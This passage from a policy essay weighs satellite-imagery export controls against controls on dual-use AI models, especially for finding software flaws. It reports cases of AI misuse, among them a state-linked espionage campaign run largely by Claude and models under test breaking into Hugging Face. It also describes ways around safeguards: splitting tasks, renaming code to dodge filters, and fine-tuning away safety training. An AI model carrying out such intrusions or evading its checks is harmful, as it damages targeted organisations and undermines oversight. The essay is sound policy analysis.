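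The record of benefits is also biased, because journalists and aid groups publish their successes while attackers usually hide theirs. Counting cases would therefore show far more good uses than bad ones, whatever the real balance. Some of what the images reveal could be learned from other sources, such as the testimony of former detainees. But the record misses some benefits too, because nobody will know if the risk of exposure by satellite stops an army from digging a mass grave.

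These biases don't fully cancel out, and they affect some conclusions more than others. The case that old, free images do little additional harm is fairly strong, because attackers have many other ways to learn where a building is. That case is much weaker for recent, sharp images of military forces during a war. The Space Review judged it highly likely that Iran used images obtained through China or Russia to choose targets, so such images probably do matter. It is still uncertain how much harm American companies would add by selling similar ones.

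### Do logs make AI misuse easier to measure?

The developer of an online AI model can keep a record of every request and answer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had pretended to be security testers, used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Investigators of the Basra attacks had no records nearly as detailed.

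AI companies can also use logs to learn how people get around access rules. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that they could use to train their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for one account to pass for an ordinary heavy user.

But a developer can count only the misuse it recognises, and misuse is hard to recognise when attackers and defenders send similar requests. Its logs don't show what users do with the answers. The developer also decides which cases to publish, and it may want to show that its monitoring works or to avoid admitting how much it missed. It has no logs when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

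A restriction could look more successful than it is if blocked attackers switch to other tools. Suppose a company blocks 100 attackers and 80 of them move to an open-weight model. The company's logs would show 100 fewer attackers, although only 20 had stopped. An outsider who saw only the company's report could not tell that the other 80 had switched.

Reports from victims and security agencies help fill this gap. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new type of attack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

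This is better evidence of harm than anything in the record on free satellite images, but it can't show whether the access rules at Anthropic and OpenAI work. Attacks rose while both companies were restricting their strongest hacking models, which could mean that the restrictions failed or that attacks would have risen faster without them. The agency's description fits attackers who could not get the best models and had to use cheaper ones. The resold access does point to a weakness in how companies control accounts.

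To tell these explanations apart, investigators would have to record which model each attacker used, how the attacker got it, and whether an older or open model could have done the same job. They would also have to study attacks that did not involve AI, since a general rise in crime could otherwise look like an effect of new models. Developers could help by matching their logs to confirmed attacks, which satellite companies could never do for a printout found in a house in Basra. Developers could then let an independent body check the results.

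## Where does the comparison between images and models fail?

AI models have several features that satellite images lack, such as the logs of an online model. Some of these differences call for tighter control of AI than of images, and others for looser control. Several could call for either, depending on whether the developer keeps the weights.

### A model can act

A satellite image gives an attacker information, but a model can also carry out part of the attack. Iran still needed missiles and crews to hit the bases it had photographed. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude explored the targets' networks, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the best public model could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company's network, at a cost of about £65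 for a full attempt.

A model can supply a skill that the attacker lacks, which is a reason to control AI more tightly. That skill was still unreliable in 2025. Claude exaggerated and invented some of its findings, so the spies had to check its work. The attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski describe also mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. OpenAI's models were being tested with reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who lowered the safeguards without isolating the test properly, and complain that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release. Satellite rules can concentrate on who takes and sells images, because an image on its owner's disk does nothing, but AI rules also need to cover testing.

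### A model's ability is general

A government can restrict images of one place, but a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in a bank's. The model can also be just as dangerous months later, whereas an image of a moving ship soon goes out of date. These differences argue for tighter control of models, but restricting a model also affects more harmless users. A farmer in Spain isn't affected when the EU delays images of the Gulf of Oman, while removing a model's ability to find flaws takes it away from every programmer who wants to check their own code. AI restrictions should therefore be narrower than satellite ones and apply to particular requests or users where possible.

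How long a restriction can work depends on how fast the restricted ability becomes cheap. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model costs more each year, but matching a given level of ability costs less. Something that once needed a world-class computing centre may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. In that world, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

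Toner therefore treats the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies should prepare their defences. This argument favours urgent work in the short run and looser control in the long run. Toner supports limited delays, and does not apply the argument to the risk that AI systems escape human control.

### An online developer can watch and refuse

A developer that offers a model online can notice and correct a mistake about a customer, but a satellite company can't take back an image it has sold. This is a reason to control online models less strictly than images. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using this advantage by checking a user's permission only when they ask for a dual-use ability, so that many more people can use the model for everything else.

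Attackers can get around such checks by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) suggests considering who the user is when deciding on each request, which helps if the attacker has not passed the identity check. Developers also weaken their control when they let customers retrain a model online. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's retraining service to undo the safety training of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten examples and for less than $0.20.

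None of these controls works on downloaded weights, so the same difference argues for tighter control of open-weight releases.

### Weights can spread in hours

A satellite takes years to build, and anyone with the right equipment can track it in orbit. A government therefore has time to write rules and knows which company to regulate. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would take about six hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. A government that wants to restrict such a model has to act before its release, which is a reason for tighter control at that stage.

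The speed of copying also makes tight control less likely to work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, note that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could rely on enriched uranium being hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck and that rival states can match the best models within months.

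Someone who has the file still needs the hardware to run it. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Compression can reduce that number, and a criminal group can rent the chips, but few people could run the model at home. The hardware requirement gives defenders a little extra time after a release, until smaller models match its capabilities.

### Capability has no single unit

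Two people who measure the resolution of the same image should get nearly the same answer. A model's ability is much harder to measure, as tests of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies show. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 took full control in none of 41 tasks based on flaws in a browser's code, while the best closed models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Yet it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

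These results could be reassuring or alarming. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as the strongest closed models' chance in a single attempt. But Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which are too few to establish its true rate. The testers had also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison does not show what ordinary customers could do with those models.

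This uncertainty is a reason to set a wider safety margin for a model than for an image. It is also a reason not to rely on any single score, since a developer can more easily prepare a model for one test than for several.

### One port and two products

Suppose a satellite company sells images of a container port at 0.3 m per pixel, and an AI company offers a model that can find flaws in the software that controls the port's cranes. A smuggler who has stolen a copy of that software wants to use the images to look for a gap in the fence and the model to help divert a container. The port's security staff could use both products to find the same weaknesses and fix them.

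At the $20 per square kilometre that the Pentagon paid in 2001, the image would cost $120. Using Mythos 5.2 to read 10 million tokens of crane software and write a million tokens of findings would also cost $120. Neither price would deter a smuggler with a valuable cargo, and raising them tenfold would mainly exclude students and small ports.

Searching for software flaws would still cost money even if the model's weights were free. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that users of open-weight models pay for computers, engineers and checking instead. Suppose a weak model reports 1,000 possible flaws and a strong one reports 100, and 50 are real in each case. Someone using the weak model has ten times as many reports to check.

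A 2 m ceiling on the image's resolution would leave one pixel for every 44 in the original. A 12 m container would cover about seven pixels instead of 325, and a one-metre gap in the fence would probably vanish, but city planners could still see the quays and large ships. A ceiling on the model's capability is much less selective, because the skill the smuggler wants is the one the port's staff need to find and repair the flaw.

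Delaying the image's release by a day hides which ship is at the quay this morning, but the fence will look the same tomorrow. Delaying the model's release helps only if the port uses the time to repair its software. A software company takes about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, so a 90-day delay would often be enough, but not if the port can stop its cranes for updates only once a year.

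Vetting customers is more effective for the model than for the image. The satellite company can ask why a customer wants the image, but a smuggler posing as a freight company can give a plausible answer. The AI company can ask for evidence that the customer is responsible for the crane software, and it can stop answering if an approved user then asks for help hiding an attack from the port's alarms. However, a small port may lack the staff to apply for access or use the results. For this reason, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes ways to give defenders better access to AI than attackers, treats critical organisations with weak security as a separate group.

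Suppose a smuggler wants satellite images of a port and uses an AI model to look for flaws in the port's crane software. Under the satellite company's licence, a government can order it to stop selling images of that port without restricting the rest of its business, though the smuggler may then buy from a foreign company. The government could order the AI company to block requests about the crane software, but the smuggler could rename parts of the code to get past the filter. A broader order would have to restrict the search for flaws in all software. That would stop the smuggler only if no similar model were available elsewhere, and it would leave many other ports with a weaker tool for finding flaws in their own software.

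### When does openness help defenders more?

A port's staff learn little from a published image of their fence because they already know where it is, but a model may find a flaw in their software that they didn't know about. This is an important argument for controlling AI less tightly than images, but defenders benefit only if they can act on what they learn.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out when publishing research is likely to reduce misuse. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether attackers could use it, whether defenders already have it, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard that fix would be to spread. Publication is most helpful to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves.

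Publishing software flaws often passes these tests, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a fix. A fix may take only weeks to write, and it removes the flaw completely and can reach users through automatic updates. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

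Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be more like the locks. Criminals had recently cloned a chief executive's voice for a phone call, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which no update can fix. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not weigh this against the other benefits of open research.

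They also rejected the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, an argument that resembles the reasoning behind the American satellite tiers. They advised researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a community that can agree on common rules, but a government whose foreign rivals ignore its rules still has to consider what those rivals will release.

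By 2026 hacking was one of the AI abilities that governments worried about most, but Shevlane and Dafoe's framework favours openness most for software. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar case from the history of automated testing tools. For years, some of these tools have been far better than people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into protecting schools, hospitals and power grids, though they accept that restricting advanced models might help for a short time.

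Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, object to giving attackers and defenders a new model at the same time. Repairing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it, and an attacker can compare the fixed program with the old one to see what changed. In their simulation, giving both sides better models increased the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely helped defenders. Giving defenders the newest model first brought the frequency back to 0.27, and the best head start was about 168 days. The simulation's success rates are estimates from five versions of GPT-5.1 playing security experts, so the result supports a head start in principle but not that specific length.

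Restricting a model may also delay defenders longer than sophisticated attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, supposes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a restricted model after 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model then would give access to more defenders than sophisticated attackers, but also to opportunistic attackers who might never have found a substitute. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

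A head start works in Commey's model only if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish per year, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders take two months on average, μ is 6. With Commey's λ of 0.95, a six-month head start succeeds about 84% of the time and a one-month head start about 38%.

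The best real evidence so far comes from Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who had specialised in the 13 firms' software found 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many elsewhere, so some of the benefit may have reached other firms' customers.

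The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses three times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by two-thirds without any attacks being prevented. The result is good evidence that disclosing more flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that the head start protected anyone. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the fixes.

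### What other comparisons capture

Landolt and colleagues prefer the comparison with software-flaw disclosure because it describes a race in which defenders need time to act. It also gives secrecy a purpose and a deadline. The comparison is weaker once the deadline passes, because fixing one flaw doesn't remove the model's ability to find others. AI also undermines disclosure by helping attackers find flaws that the original finders are still keeping secret.

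Supporters of DNA-synthesis screening think it covers a physical step that controls on satellite images and software don't. A digital design for a virus can't infect anyone until somebody makes the physical material. Companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence with lists of dangerous ones and send possible matches to staff for review, according to *CRC-Screen* (2026). Governments can strengthen this check without deciding who may use every AI model, and the check also works against attackers who used no AI.

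The check can miss very short DNA fragments and AI-designed proteins that work like known toxins but have different sequences. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes how the think tank's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes adding checks on users, like those banks run on customers, because nobody can reliably predict from a new sequence whether it is dangerous. Research institutions would vouch for their researchers, and the AI provider would watch for work that did not fit a user's stated purpose. *BioTIER* (2026) warns that users can share their logins and that an identity check does not reveal a user's intent. The comparison with DNA fails for hacking, because an attacker can find and exploit a flaw without ordering anything physical.

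Encryption may be the closest match for open weights. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that both run on ordinary computers, have many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, but court rulings and later administrations rolled the controls back, and online banking came to depend on encryption. But encryption mostly protects its user and can't break into a company by itself.

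### Are satellites the wrong model altogether?

The case for abandoning the satellite comparison is that secrecy protects less when the secret is a model. Hiding a ship's position can protect the ship even if its crew does nothing, but the flaws a model can find are still there after the model is hidden, until somebody repairs them. An official relying on the comparison might count the people kept away from a model, though counting the repaired systems would be more useful.

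The satellite comparison also assumes a few visible suppliers and years of warning. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government trying to keep an AI ability scarce will have to restrict open weights, then online access, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. Each extra step would further burden people who had done nothing wrong.

This objection is convincing against long restrictions on models that find software flaws, and against treating denied access as a success in itself. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore satellites, because the rival comparisons also have gaps. Anthropic, like Planet and Vantor, runs a service that hospitals and armies use every day, while a researcher who reports a software flaw does not. The US government was able to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from customers worldwide within 90 minutes.
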